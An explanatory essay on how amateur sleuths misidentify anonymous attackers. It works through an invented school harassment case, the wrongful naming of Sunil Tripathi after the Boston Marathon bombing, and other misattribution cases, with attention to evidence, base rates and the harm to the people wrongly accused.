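# Misidentifying Anonymous Attackers: How Amateurs Name the Wrong Person, and Who Is Harmed

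## What it takes to identify an anonymous attacker

Attribution means claiming that a particular person carried out an anonymous act or wrote an anonymous text. Police officers, security researchers and literary scholars do it professionally, and people under attack do it too. Someone who receives threats from an anonymous account usually wants to know who is behind it, and friends and strangers often offer to help. Amateur attribution is attribution by people who have no legal power to obtain records and no duty to test their conclusions before acting on them. It sometimes finds the right person, but Dannhauser (2024) notes in *Protecting the Innocent* that when it names the wrong one, the threats and harassment that follow can reach both that innocent person and their family.

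In an invented example, Hanna, a pupil in a school of 500, receives eleven abusive messages over three weeks through an app that hides who sends them. She suspects Joel, a classmate she has quarrelled with. Looking for proof, she finds a public gaming account that once used the same odd insult as one of the messages, and a friend tells her the account is Joel's. She now believes Joel sent the messages.

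### Four claims in one accusation

"Joel sent the messages" sounds like a single claim. By the route Hanna took, it depends on four:

1. One author wrote all the messages.
2. That author controls the gaming account.
3. The gaming account belongs to a particular person.
4. That person is Joel, her classmate, and not someone similar.

If any of these is false, Joel could still be the sender, but Hanna's evidence no longer points to him.

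Most people assume the first claim without noticing. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant (2022) argues that attributing a text makes sense only if there is already an argument for assuming that one person wrote it, or wrote a specified part of it. Grant, a linguist who has worked on criminal cases, thinks this assumption is reasonable for a sexually explicit message but less so for a commercial extortion letter or a defamatory blog post. He also distinguishes the person who writes the words from the people who edit the text and from whoever signs it off. At Hanna's school, one pupil might have written the first four messages and another, who had heard about them, the rest. Two friends could also have written them together on one phone. If the odd insult appears only in message six, it may not be evidence of who wrote the other ten.

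The only evidence for the second claim is that one insult. Pupils of the same age watch the same videos and pick up the same phrases, so the author of message six and the owner of the gaming account could easily be different people who learned it from the same source.

For the third claim, the difficulty lies in machines and accounts rather than texts. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three answers to the question of who is responsible for an attack on a computer: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. In one of his examples, network records show that an office worker's computer deleted a colleague's file, but she denies touching it. She may be lying or have forgotten, someone may have tricked her, or someone else may have posed as her. The records are correct in every case, but they show only which machine deleted the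 file. A gaming account likewise doesn't establish who was using it. An older brother may have opened it and a sister may use it now, or its owner may have left it logged in on a library computer.

In *In Re: Order Approving the Amendment of Pa Rule of Evidence 901*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania adopted a rule that sets out ways to connect digital evidence with a person, such as testimony from somebody with personal knowledge or content that identifies the author. Proof that a person owned, controlled or had access to the account or device at the relevant time also counts, but only if it is corroborated by "circumstances indicating authorship". Under that rule, Hanna would need more than proof that the account is Joel's.

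The fourth claim needs checking even though it seems like a minor detail. The friend who said "Joel's" may have meant the Joel in the year above, or may have repeated what somebody else said about a Joel at another school.

An accusation that depends on four fairly safe claims is less safe than any one of them. If each claim is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about two in three. Strong evidence for one claim also doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. If Hanna found twenty more phrases common to the messages and the gaming account, they would greatly strengthen the second claim but not the fourth, and she could still be accusing the wrong Joel.

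### Who could have done it

The candidate pool is everyone who could have sent the messages, including people Hanna hasn't thought of. Her list of suspects has perhaps five names, but the pool includes the other 499 pupils, former pupils, staff, brothers and sisters, a cousin with a grudge, and strangers who came across her online.

How much she can learn from comparing those five depends on whether the sender is one of them. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025), a paper on identifying authors by computer, gives the usual definitions. In closed-set identification the author is always among the candidates, and the task is to pick the most likely one. In open-set identification the author may be none of them, and the method has to detect that. (Grant uses "open-set" a little differently, for cases where the number of candidates is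 unknown or very large.)

The same evidence can be much stronger in a closed set, where the attacker is known to be one of the suspects, than in an open one. If a reliable witness saw one of the five sending the messages, but not which one, then evidence that Joel fits better than the other four is a reason to think it was Joel. Without the witness, Joel could fit best even if all five were innocent, because somebody always fits best. Computer methods have the same problem. *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals* (Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues, 2019) found that a simple statistical classifier was nearly perfect at recognising authors in a closed set, but that a more robust method was clearly needed once the set was opened and the pool enlarged.

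Eyewitnesses face a similar problem. In *Eyewitness Error*, the Center on Wrongful Convictions warns that witnesses who see people side by side tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, and that these relative judgments are often inaccurate. It recommends that police show witnesses one person at a time, and that the officer doing so not know which one is the suspect. Hanna has no such safeguards when she goes through her classmates in her head.

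In casework, Grant writes, the police or other investigators define the closed set of candidates and are responsible for the evidence that it is closed. The linguist can then give a conditional opinion that, of these candidates, the evidence is stronger for A than for any other. Hanna defined the set herself, and nobody will ask her to justify it.

She may have started with Joel and looked only at him, rather than comparing five people. In that case she is making a yes-or-no decision about one person, which specialists call verification. Grant regards verification as structurally harder than choosing among candidates. An analyst can describe two texts as close in style, but has no principled way to measure that closeness and no well-defined threshold beyond which it means a common author.

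### Right names, wrong names and no name

A single accusation is either right or wrong, so we can judge a method only over many cases. Imagine 100 schools like Hanna's, each with a pupil in her position. One investigator uses the same method in all of them and considers only the school's pupils as suspects. In 80 schools, the sender is a pupil there. The investigator names the right pupil in 40 of these, names the wrong one in 8, and says she cannot tell in 32. In the other 20 schools, the sender is an outsider. She wrongly names a pupil in 4 of these and names no one in 16.

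She has named 52 pupils and been right about 40 of them, so her precision, the share of her identifications that are correct, is 77%. Her recall, the share of identifiable senders she correctly named, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. She abstained in the other 48 cases by answering "cannot tell". If she had named a pupil in each of those cases, she might have caught a few more senders and raised her recall, but she would also have accused 48 more pupils. The 16 accused in schools where the sender was an outsider would all have been innocent.

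The investigator's 12 errors are of two kinds, which *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) counts separately. The paper studies deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account. One kind of error is a wrong guess when the right candidate is present. The other is any guess when the right candidate is absent, since the only correct response then is to abstain. According to the paper, the difficulty of the task depends on the number of candidates and the prior probability that the right one is among them, both of which are typically unknown in practice.

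The second factor can make a seemingly good method unreliable. Suppose the investigator is just as skilled, but the sender is a pupil in only 20 of the 100 schools and an outsider in the other 80. In the 20 pupil cases, she now names the right pupil 10 times and a wrong one twice. In the 80 outsider cases, she names an innocent pupil 16 times. Her recall is still 50%, but her precision has dropped to 36%, so most of the pupils she accuses are innocent. Hanna can't judge how far to trust a method limited to her school unless she has some idea how likely it is that her tormentor is a pupil there.

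### Misidentification and the wrongs next to it

If Hanna accuses Joel of sending the messages because she wrongly believes he did, she has misidentified him. If she knows he didn't send them, she has made a knowingly false accusation. Joel may suffer the same harm either way, but the remedies differ because better evidence can correct only the mistake. The National Registry of Exonerations, in *Interpreting Registry Data*, separates the two in its list of factors behind wrongful convictions, with one category for witnesses who mistook the exonerated person for someone they saw and another for perjury or false accusation. Some cases fall in between, where an accuser believes what she says but has deliberately avoided finding out more.

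Doxxing is publishing someone's identity or private details without consent, even if the person has been correctly identified. If Joel did send the messages and Hanna posts his full name and address, she has still doxxed him. If he is innocent, she has also accused the wrong person. Sanford's *Outfoxing Doxing*, a series on US federal law and the law of the state of Georgia, explains why the target of an accurate dox often has no civil claim. Privacy suits generally require that the information was private, and names and addresses often appear in public records. Defamation law protects reputation against falsehood, so it is little help against a true statement. Some states have made doxxing itself an offence. It is a misdemeanour in California, and Kentucky makes it a crime and also lets the victim sue.

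A wrongful conviction is an error a court makes after the accused had a chance to respond, and a mistaken identification may have led to it. Amateur attribution can do harm without any court. Joel may learn that his schoolmates have decided he is guilty before he knows what he is accused of.

### What amateurs lack and what they have

Investigators with legal powers can find out who is behind an account. Lin describes how they start from an internet address, subpoena the service provider to learn which subscriber was using it at the time, and then visit that subscriber with a search warrant for the computer. This can fail too, since a provider may keep the relevant logs only briefly. Hanna cannot make the app reveal who holds the sending account, and she has no right to examine Joel's phone.

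She also has no duty to look for evidence that points away from her suspect, which may matter more. Under the College of Policing's *Understanding the process, your role and obligations* (2023), guidance for officers in England and Wales, an investigator who has a suspect must investigate "towards and away from the suspect", an obligation that comes from a 1996 statute. Officers should also consider alternative explanations and stay open to changing their minds, even about who is the victim and who is the suspect. The guidance's evidence review found good evidence that open-mindedness helps protect investigators from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour whatever supports an existing belief. Officers do not always meet this standard, and their failures contribute to some wrongful convictions. But a defence lawyer can ask an officer which other pupils he looked at, and nobody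 is in a position to ask Hanna.

The Berkeley Protocol of 2020, a professional standard from outside the police, sets out principles such as accuracy and accountability for investigations that rely on publicly available material. According to Dannhauser, it covers people who work for organisations, but not volunteers whom organisations invite to help or individuals acting alone. She thinks that expanding the protocol could help with the volunteers, but that eliminating the risk from individuals would be nearly impossible.

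Amateurs have some advantages over the police. Suppose message four mocks a remark that Hanna made in a chemistry lesson, with fourteen other pupils in the room. Hanna would recognise the reference, which a detective would miss, and it could shrink the candidate pool more than any software would. She also has time, and friends who can search through far more accounts than an officer with forty other cases. But the pupils will have repeated a funny remark by lunchtime, so the pool also includes everyone they told. Twenty friends also help less if they all start from Hanna's suspicion, because they will all look at Joel.

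It also matters how she shares the chemistry detail. The school or the police can treat it as a lead and check it, but posting it with Joel's name would publicly accuse him.

### More likely to be true, or only more certain

Over the following week Hanna collects more evidence. Joel follows a comedian whose catchphrase appears in two of the messages. He looked nervous when a friend mentioned Hanna's name. Several people have told her they heard it was him. She feels surer with each item, and by Friday she has no doubt. Has any of this made the accusation more likely to be true, or has it only made her more confident?

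Hanna can test her evidence by asking what she would expect to see if somebody else had sent the messages. Half the year group may follow that comedian. A boy who has heard that he is under suspicion will look nervous whether or not he did it. The people who "heard it was him" may have heard it from Hanna's own friends, in which case they are repeating her suspicion. Evidence is independent if it would not have appeared merely because earlier evidence or suspicion did, so neither the nervousness nor the rumour qualifies. The link to the comedian does, but it is weak evidence if half the year group shares it.

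Now suppose that message twelve arrives while Joel is on a school trip and the teachers are holding everyone's phones. This is evidence in Joel's favour, and it doesn't depend on Hanna's suspicion. It should count for more than everything she gathered during the week, unless the app lets users schedule messages or someone other than the sender of the earlier messages wrote this one.

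## How a crowd named the wrong man after the Boston Marathon bombing

At 2:49 pm on Monday 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring about 260. By the time the FBI named the bombers on Friday morning, people had wrongly named Sunil Tripathi in thousands of posts. Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in nearby Providence, had gone missing a month before the bombing. He had nothing to do with the attack and had died weeks before it.

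At Hanna's school, several pupils "heard it was" Joel, perhaps all from the same friends. Something similar happened to Tripathi on a much larger scale, but in public posts, so researchers and journalists could later trace many of the steps. Repeating a claim adds no evidence, so a thousand people repeating a post make it no more likely to be true. What matters at each step in Boston is whether the newest person to speak knew something relevant that the earlier ones did not.

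### Looking for people with bags

Reddit is a website of forums that its users create and run. The day after the bombing, a user set up a forum called r/findbostonbombers, where volunteers collected photographs of the marathon crowd and searched them for suspects. The forum gained more than 3,000 members in less than half a day, according to Vice's *Reddit Wants the Boston Bomber's Blood*, and had about 5,000 by Thursday, according to Digital Trends' *Crowdsourced or Mobsourced*.

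The forum's moderator told members to "find people carrying black bags," in a post quoted in The Week's *The Boston manhunt*, a reprint of a Washington Post account. Members were to post anyone who looked suspicious, and others would then look for that person in the rest of the pictures. The moderator argued that thousands of people could do this faster and better than a few very smart investigators.

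But many spectators at a marathon carry bags. Another moderator told Vice that the hunt was like the picture puzzle *Where's Waldo*, except that "we don't know what Waldo looks like". With so little evidence, some members judged people by their appearance. One listed 13 men, none of them white, and the moderator said the list showed that its author was suspicious of Arabs.

The official investigators were also looking through pictures for people with bags. More than a dozen of them went through hundreds of hours of video in a Boston warehouse, and one agent watched the same segment 400 times. Eventually they noticed two men in caps who had arrived with heavy black bags and walked away without them. Few innocent spectators would have left their bags behind, and a single photograph of a man with a bag can't show whether he did. The investigators also had a witness, a man who had just lost both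 legs, who remembered something nobody could have learned from the photographs: someone had looked straight at him and put a backpack on the ground.

The forum banned personal information, and the moderator who spoke to Vice said that any evidence would go straight to the FBI, but anyone could see the pictures in the meantime. On Thursday the New York Post put two innocent young runners on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) reports that they had come to public attention after hundreds of amateur sleuths pored over their images. HuffPost's *Boston Bombing Subreddit Gets Stern Warning From Moderators* reports that the forum's founder threatened to ban anyone who posted the runners' details, but he could not stop a newspaper from publishing their pictures.

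### From a resemblance to a name

Shortly after 5 pm that Thursday, the FBI published photographs and video of the two men in caps, whom it called suspect one and suspect two. Officials later said they did this partly to limit the harm to people wrongly accused online and in the news. PBS NewsHour's *FBI releases photos of suspects at briefing* records the appeal by the agent in charge, Richard DesLauriers. He told the public to look only at these images, to send any information to the FBI by telephone or through a website, and not to act themselves. He expected a friend, neighbour, colleague or relative would know the men.

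About two hours later, Tripathi's name appeared on Twitter. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, point to a 7:39 pm tweet in which a former high-school classmate said he looked like suspect two. The World (2016), drawing on the Atlantic, instead reports that the classmate wrote on Reddit that she thought she saw him in surveillance footage. She may have posted on both sites, or one of the reports may be wrong.

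It is also unclear where the comparison started. A Reddit user asked, "Is missing student Sunil Tripathi Marathon Bomber #2?" Starbird and colleagues say this thread appeared shortly after the classmate's tweet. But in a follow-up from the same research group, *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015) judge that the rumour probably existed elsewhere, for example on Reddit, before it reached Twitter.

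Many accounts blame r/findbostonbombers for the thread identifying Tripathi, but Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager, told BuzzFeed News that the main thread was in a different forum (*Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*). After the FBI's appeal, the moderators of r/findbostonbombers had said they would delete any picture that could not be of the two suspects. The hunt for bags and the Reddit thread about Tripathi are both well documented, but it is less certain that the hunt led to the thread.

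Unlike most people, the classmate knew what Tripathi looked like in person, so her remark was a little evidence. But she was comparing a memory with a grainy picture of a man in a cap. When millions of people look at a picture like that, many will know someone who resembles the man in it, and at most one of those lookalikes can be him.

This resemblance probably caught on partly because Tripathi's family had spent a month publicising his face. Anyone who wanted to check the comparison could immediately find photographs of him and a news report that he had disappeared. Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* describes Reddit users connecting the FBI pictures to that report. A young man whose family had never searched for him could have looked just as much like suspect two without anyone online thinking of him.

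Maddock and colleagues describe the first two tweets in their collection, sent at 7:38 and 7:47 pm, as apparently independent observations. The first writer cautioned that the photographs were too grainy to say for sure, while the second called Tripathi one of the bombers. Even if neither had seen the other's post, both were looking at the same FBI pictures, so if poor image quality made suspect two look like Tripathi, it could have misled them both. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a retweet, but much weaker than matching accounts from two people who had each seen him at the marathon.

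Some of what then looked like fresh evidence existed only because people already suspected him. That evening, hateful posts began to appear on the Facebook page his family had set up to find him. The family took the page down shortly after 10 pm because strangers were calling him a terrorist. A Twitter user remarked that the page had vanished and called this "weird", but the rumour itself had led to the page's removal, just as Hanna's suspicions had made Joel nervous.

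Other people argued against the match. One Reddit user wrote, "Leave the missing guy alone." A Twitter user pointed out that Tripathi was 6 ft 2 in and that suspect two did not look that tall. This was a better contribution than most because it tested the rumour against an independent fact about Tripathi.

### The police scanner

Late on Thursday the bombers killed a police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and stole a car. Police caught up with them in Watertown, where one was fatally injured and the other escaped. Many people followed the chase on police radio scanners, and some posted what they heard on Reddit.

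At 2:43 am on Friday, a Twitter user wrote that the Boston police had "identified the names" and gave them as Mike Mulugeta for suspect one and Sunil Tripathi for suspect two. (Starbird and colleagues print the time as pm, evidently a slip, since the bombers' real names were public by that afternoon.) Seven minutes later, a second user posted nearly the same words but credited the identification to the "BPD scanner".

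An officer mentioned someone called Mulugeta over the radio, in a matter unrelated to the bombing, and spelled out the name. The Columbia Journalism Review's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) gives the officer's words as "M as in Mike, Mulugeta". A listener mistook "Mike" for a first name. Luther's *#BostonBombing* summarises an investigation by Alexis Madrigal of the Atlantic, who found both the recording and the tweet that garbled it.

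Nobody has found a similar origin for Tripathi's name. The man who posted the 2:43 tweet claimed to have heard it on a scanner, as did many of the amateur sleuths Madrigal interviewed. Madrigal found no trace of it in the recordings, and allowed that the man might have been mistaken or the recordings might be incomplete. Later accounts are more definite. Maddock and colleagues write that the scanner never called Tripathi a suspect, and CJR writes that it never mentioned him. The recordings make that very likely, though any gaps would leave some doubt. The other people's memories of hearing the name are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who didn't note it down before reading the tweet may have been remembering the tweet. At least one journalist also reported as fact that Tripathi's name had come up on the police scanner, in an article critical of Reddit's speculation (Hern, 2013,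 *When crowdsourcing goes wrong*).

Even if an officer had said "Tripathi" over the radio that night, it would not have proved that Tripathi was a suspect. Officers say names over the radio for many reasons, and this one might have been passing on a tip from somebody who had read Reddit. Mulugeta's name was on the scanner, and he was not a suspect.

The scanner claim convinced people when the photographs hadn't because it seemed to offer independent evidence. Until then, the whole case against Tripathi had rested on his resemblance to one man in the FBI's pictures. If the police had named him, they would presumably have had something else, such as fingerprints or a witness. People who had heard "Mulugeta" on their own scanners may also have thought this partly confirmed the tweet and trusted the rest of it.

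Between 8 pm and 2 am, Twitter users linked Tripathi to the bombing one to three times a minute, and most of them were speculating. Between 2:40 and 3 am, false posts rose from 40 per ten minutes to 4,690.

Journalists helped spread the two names. Luther writes that a CBS cameraman and a BuzzFeed reporter quickly retweeted the post containing them, and that larger outlets and the hacker collective Anonymous spread it further. Readers could reasonably have supposed that a journalist had checked with the police, though a journalist who simply retweets a post knows only what it says. Maddock and colleagues later found that 80% of the tweets stating Tripathi's guilt as fact were retweets.

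Shortly before 5 am, another burst followed a tweet that claimed to show Tripathi in the same photograph as the eight-year-old boy the bombs had killed. Tripathi had died weeks earlier, so the person in the picture must have been somebody else, but the photograph looked like a new kind of evidence.

By about 5:20 am, users were quoting an NBC statement that Tripathi was not a suspect. The FBI and news organisations named Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev at around 6:40.

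### What the family endured

Sangeeta Tripathi, Sunil's sister, told GBH that journalists called her more than 58 times between 3:00 and 4:11 that morning. Reporters from AP, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters, among others, contacted the family, according to CJR, and television crews came to their home. One reporter left a voicemail saying that her brother had been named on the police scanner as a potential suspect. The family had spent more than a month hoping for a call from him, and their mother kept wanting to answer the phone in case it was Sunil.

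The media siege ended within about three hours. The Tripathis rang back every journalist who had called, to say that they were still looking for Sunil. They put the Facebook page up again, and thousands of people photographed messages to him written on their hands. On 23 April, his body was found in the water off Providence. He had taken his own life on 16 March, the day he disappeared, about a month before the bombing.

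Reddit had apologised the day before. Martin wrote to the family privately on Friday and published an apology on Monday, in which he regretted "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation". The statement also showed that the company knew of the danger. Reddit had banned personal information a few years earlier, The World reported, because attempts to identify people had often picked out innocent ones, but it had hoped that the search for the bombers would be different. The founder of r/findbostonbombers answered "Not even slightly" when users asked him whether the forum had been worth it.

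### How well did the crowd correct itself?

A study of Twitter after the 2010 earthquake in Chile found roughly as many posts denying false rumours as affirming them, which encouraged the hope that online crowds correct their own mistakes. To test this on the Boston bombing, Starbird and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets, from 4.7 million accounts, that contained "boston", "bomb", "explosion", "marathon" or "blast". They chose three rumours that had turned out to be false and classed each tweet about them as spreading the rumour, correcting it, or neither.

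| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A young girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US forces or security contractors were behind the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The Tripathi rumour had the best ratio of the three, and it was the only one in which corrections eventually outnumbered false posts. But the ratio overstates how well the crowd corrected itself. Corrections overtook false posts for good at about 6:48 am, when users were already sharing the real suspect's name. Many of the later corrections were reprimands to those who had accused Tripathi, and they came too late to spare his family any of the calls. While it was still possible to limit the damage, false posts outnumbered corrections by much more than five to one.

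Some people got it right in time. At 3:20 am, half an hour after the scanner claim took off, a user wrote that the scanner had not named Tripathi. This person had apparently been listening to the scanner, while most of the surrounding posts repeated other posts. Readers could not have told the difference from the way Twitter displayed them.

In 2015 the researchers recoded the same 29,416 tweets into finer categories. Excluding tweets that were unrelated, neutral or unclear, they counted 19,024 that stated the rumour as fact, 2,620 that speculated, 1,222 that passed it on with some doubt, 546 that questioned it and 4,110 that corrected it. Two people coded each distinct tweet, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 70 to 90% of tweets, depending on the rumour, and had particular trouble telling misinformation from speculation. The counts are therefore approximate, but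 no plausible recoding would make the tweets that questioned or corrected the rumour as numerous as those that spread it.

The collection also has gaps. Twitter limited how fast the researchers could gather tweets, their system failed several times, and their search missed tweets that named Tripathi without using any of the five search words. More importantly, they counted tweets rather than readers. A tweet from someone with a million followers counts the same as a tweet from someone with ten, and nobody knows how many readers believed what they saw.

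Aditi Gupta and two colleagues examined nearly 8 million tweets from the week of the bombing and classed 29% as rumours or fake content, 20% as accurate information and most of the rest as opinion, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013). A later study of four false rumours, two from the marathon and two from Hurricane Sandy, found that 86 to 91% of active users spread them, according to Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods*. The researchers chose rumours already known to be false, so that figure doesn't measure how often users spread falsehoods in general. But it suggests that someone the crowd has just named can't rely on other users to object.

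### Should crowds ever investigate?

Two days after the bombing, Madrigal wrote that investigating it was not a job for the crowd, even if technology made it possible. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist and expert on crowdsourcing, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that fighting crime should be left to professionals. The results of the hunt for bags support their view. Digital Trends judged that virtually everything r/findbostonbombers had produced before the FBI's appeal was wrong, which would put its precision close to zero.

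I think a blanket rule goes too far, though, because the crowd did quite different kinds of work that week.

Hern divides the search into two stages. Before the FBI released its pictures, Reddit users were looking for anyone suspicious and had no way to confirm a guess. Afterwards they had a particular face to recognise, which a large audience does well. In 2011, for example, the FBI publicised photographs of the companion of James "Whitey" Bulger, a fugitive Boston gangster. Someone recognised her and told the FBI, and she and Bulger were in custody within about two days.

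Reddit users were also useful in that second stage. Within minutes they had identified the suspects' hats, and one user posted a photograph that appeared to show one of the men and said it had gone to the FBI. Another user, who claimed to work at a motel, thought both men had checked in the day before and asked how to tell the FBI. This user may well have been mistaken, but an agent could have checked the motel's register.

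Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photojournalist, told CJR that he used Reddit's scanner transcripts to decide where to go. They led him to an FBI search and a National Guard staging area, and he could see both for himself when he arrived. He also advised the transcribers that it was unethical to share the names of suspects, victims or people who happened to be in the area. Naming the wrong man harmed the Tripathis far more than a wrong location would have harmed DiPaola, who would have wasted a trip.

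Twelve years later, in December 2025, there was a shooting at Tripathi's own university, Brown. A Reddit post forwarded to police helped them find the attacker. The user who wrote it had encountered the man in person and described his car, which gave police something to search for. Other users falsely accused a student. A rule against all amateur investigation might have prevented both the useful post and the harmful accusation. Nobody has counted how many useless or false posts accompanied the useful one, so this one success doesn't show that such crowds are usually right.

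### What separates a lead from an accusation

The classmate's remark could have been a good lead if she had phoned the FBI and said that suspect two looked like someone she knew at school. DesLauriers had asked for that kind of call. An agent could have compared Tripathi's height with the video, spoken to his family and dropped the lead. The family might have had one distressing conversation instead of many through the night.

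A person sending a lead describes what they saw, rather than what they concluded, to someone who can check it. If the lead is wrong, the recipient can catch the mistake before it spreads. The same sentence posted publicly reaches thousands of people who have no way to check it, and they may repeat it or write to the family of the person it describes.

Leads can also burden an investigation. Investigators already had some 2,000 of them before the appeal, and Boston's police commissioner said the volume of pictures and video "almost became a management problem". After the appeal, according to Star-Advertiser's *Photos force suspects' move, breaking bombing case*, 300,000 hits a minute overwhelmed the FBI's website, and it is unclear how much the resulting tips helped. One caller, however, was the brothers' aunt, who identified them. She had known them for years, unlike strangers comparing photographs.

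Daren Brabham, another crowdsourcing researcher, proposed in Communications of the ACM that police prepare an official website for leads, so that the public would know where to send them in an emergency. This seems sensible, but it would not have been enough in Boston, where people began naming Tripathi in public about two hours after the FBI announced a telephone line and a website for tips on Thursday afternoon. Closing the forum might not have helped either, if Martin was right that the main thread was elsewhere.

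The tentative wording of many early posts did not protect the Tripathis either. The Reddit thread was phrased as a question, and one of the first tweets included the caveat that the pictures were too grainy to be sure. The abuse had already begun when the family took down their Facebook page on Thursday night. At that point, most of the tweets about Sunil were speculation, and the scanner claim was still more than four hours away.

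## When the victim names a suspect

Most of the people who accused Tripathi knew nothing about him beyond a photograph. Someone who has received anonymous abuse for months has much more evidence. She has read every message, understands the references, and usually knows who holds a grudge against her, so her friends have some reason to listen when she names someone. But she has also been frightened for months, and any answer may feel better to her than none.

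Her reasoning often runs like this, with Hanna's suspicion of Joel as the example:

1. The sender knows private things about me.
2. Joel knows those things.
3. Joel dislikes me.
4. The messages sound like Joel.
5. So Joel sent them.

The first four statements can all be true and the fifth still be false. They establish that Joel fits a description of the sender. To conclude that he sent the messages, Hanna also needs to know that nobody else fits it about as well, and she hasn't checked.

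Suppose 60 people know the private details, because Hanna told a few friends and they told others. If a fifth of them dislike her, that leaves 12, and if a third of those write roughly the way the sender does, that leaves four. Her clues have narrowed 60 people to four, but if Joel is the only one of the four whose dislike she knows about, he will look to her like the only possible sender. The count also assumes that her description of the sender is right. If the sender doesn't dislike her, or learned the details in a way she hasn't imagined, he or she may not be among the four.

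### Who knows the private details

The sender of a message that mentions something private may have learned it from someone other than the victim, though she naturally thinks of the people she told. Private details spread, as Hanna's remark in the chemistry lesson did. If Hanna told two friends about her parents' separation and her aunt wrote about it on Facebook, dozens of people besides Joel may know, including some she has never met.

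A stranger can also collect this kind of knowledge from far away. Amanda Todd, a 15-year-old in British Columbia, took her own life in October 2012 after an online blackmailer had tormented her. In a video she made a few weeks earlier, she said he knew her address, her school and the names of her relatives and friends, which made him sound local. Within days of her death, people acting in the name of Anonymous published the name and address of a man in the Vancouver area. Police investigated and found the allegation baseless. In 2022 a Canadian jury convicted a Dutch man of extorting and harassing her.

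In Beal City, a small community in Michigan, a mother sent abusive texts from unknown numbers to her own daughter and the daughter's boyfriend. The texts began in late 2020, when the girl was about 13, and continued on and off for more than a year, sometimes dozens in a day. Because they used teenage slang, referred to events at school and seemed jealous of the couple, families and officials looked for another pupil, and investigators questioned a classmate. Records from the company whose app had disguised the mother's number led investigators to her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to two counts of stalking a minor and went to prison.

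The clues in Beal City were accurate, but people drew the wrong conclusion from them. The mother knew what happened at school and how teenagers talk from living with her daughter. She fit the first premise better than any classmate did. People overlooked her because of the third premise, which led them to look for someone who disliked the girl, and they didn't think of her mother.

That premise is weaker than it looks. The idea that whoever sends abuse must dislike the recipient is a guess about the motive of someone the victim hasn't identified. Even if the sender does dislike Hanna, she may not know it, because the sender could be a jealous friend who has hidden it well.

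In a 2025 documentary, the mother said that someone else had sent the first messages and that she had begun sending her own in the hope of finding out who. If that is true, investigators identified only one of the two senders.

Cases like this become documentaries because they are surprising, so they are weak evidence of how often a parent or best friend is responsible. Hanna has no reason to suspect her mother, but she could list everyone who knew the details before asking which of them has a grudge.

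### Who is known to dislike the victim

For more than five years an anonymous blogger wrote abusive posts about Marieke Hardy, an Australian writer and television personality. In November 2011 Hardy joined the many women who were using the Twitter hashtag #mencallmethings to describe the abuse they received from men online. According to AFP's *Australian sues Twitter over hate blog* (2012), she told her more than 60,000 followers that she was naming and shaming her "anonymous" bully. She linked to a post on her own blog that named Joshua Meggitt, a Melbourne man who had not written the hate blog, and showed his photograph.

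It is unclear how Hardy settled on him, since she took the post down within days and the later settlement was confidential. But TV Tonight's *Marieke Hardy target of hate campaign* (2011) reports that in a blog post that June, Meggitt had criticised Hardy and the other panellists on *First Tuesday Book Club*, a television programme. If she had seen his post, she would have had evidence that he disliked her work.

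Many other people disliked her work too. Australian Tumbleweeds' *It Hardy seems fair* (2011), a post on a comedy blog, condemned the abuse but repeated the blog's earlier view that Hardy's writing wasn't all that funny. On the third premise, the people who wrote that post were as good suspects as Meggitt. Hostility is better evidence when few people could feel it, and it hardly narrows the list of suspects when the victim appears on national television.

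One detail in Hardy's post suggested that Meggitt was not her bully. She wrote that she was a little surprised he was a father, because the hate blog read like the work of somebody who lived alone. Such impressions are unreliable, so this was only slight evidence that she had the wrong man. But she seems to have taken the mismatch as a curious fact about her bully rather than as a reason to check. She said she had known who he was for months, and people rarely keep testing a belief once they feel sure of it.

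In a comment under the Tumbleweeds post, one of the blog's writers mentioned unspecified reports that Meggitt had not yet moved to Australia when the hate blog began. If those reports were right, checking the dates may have been a better test and might have stopped the accusation before anyone published it.

The day after Hardy's post, the hate blog's author denied being the man she had named. The denial was true, but it gave readers little reason to change their minds, because a guilty man would have written the same thing. He supposedly also claimed to have used his computer skills to shift the blame onto an innocent person. Nobody appears to have confirmed this, and he could have invented it to enjoy the confusion.

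On 23 December Hardy apologised to Meggitt and his family. Inforrm's *Twitter Libel Actions in Three Jurisdictions* (2012) reproduces the apology and gives the reported settlement as A$15,000, while AFP reports A$13,000. Meggitt's lawyer then took action against Twitter over the original tweet and the retweets, and said that many of the retweets and comments were "far worse". In *Hateful blogging*, the legal magazine Justinian said the case had two victims, and thought Hardy could have asked for legal disclosure of who was behind the Google-hosted blog.

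### When the sender wants someone else blamed

The fourth premise is that the messages sound like Joel. Comparing writing styles raises difficult questions, but a simpler problem is that the sender decides how the messages sound. Anyone who has sat near Joel in class can use his favourite insult, misspell the words he misspells and mention the street he lives on.

Somebody trying to frame Joel would want to satisfy every premise in Hanna's argument, so they would use private details that he knows, mention his quarrel with her and copy his writing style. Joel could then fit better than anybody else because the sender had arranged it. In Beal City, prosecutors said the mother had tried to direct suspicion towards a classmate.

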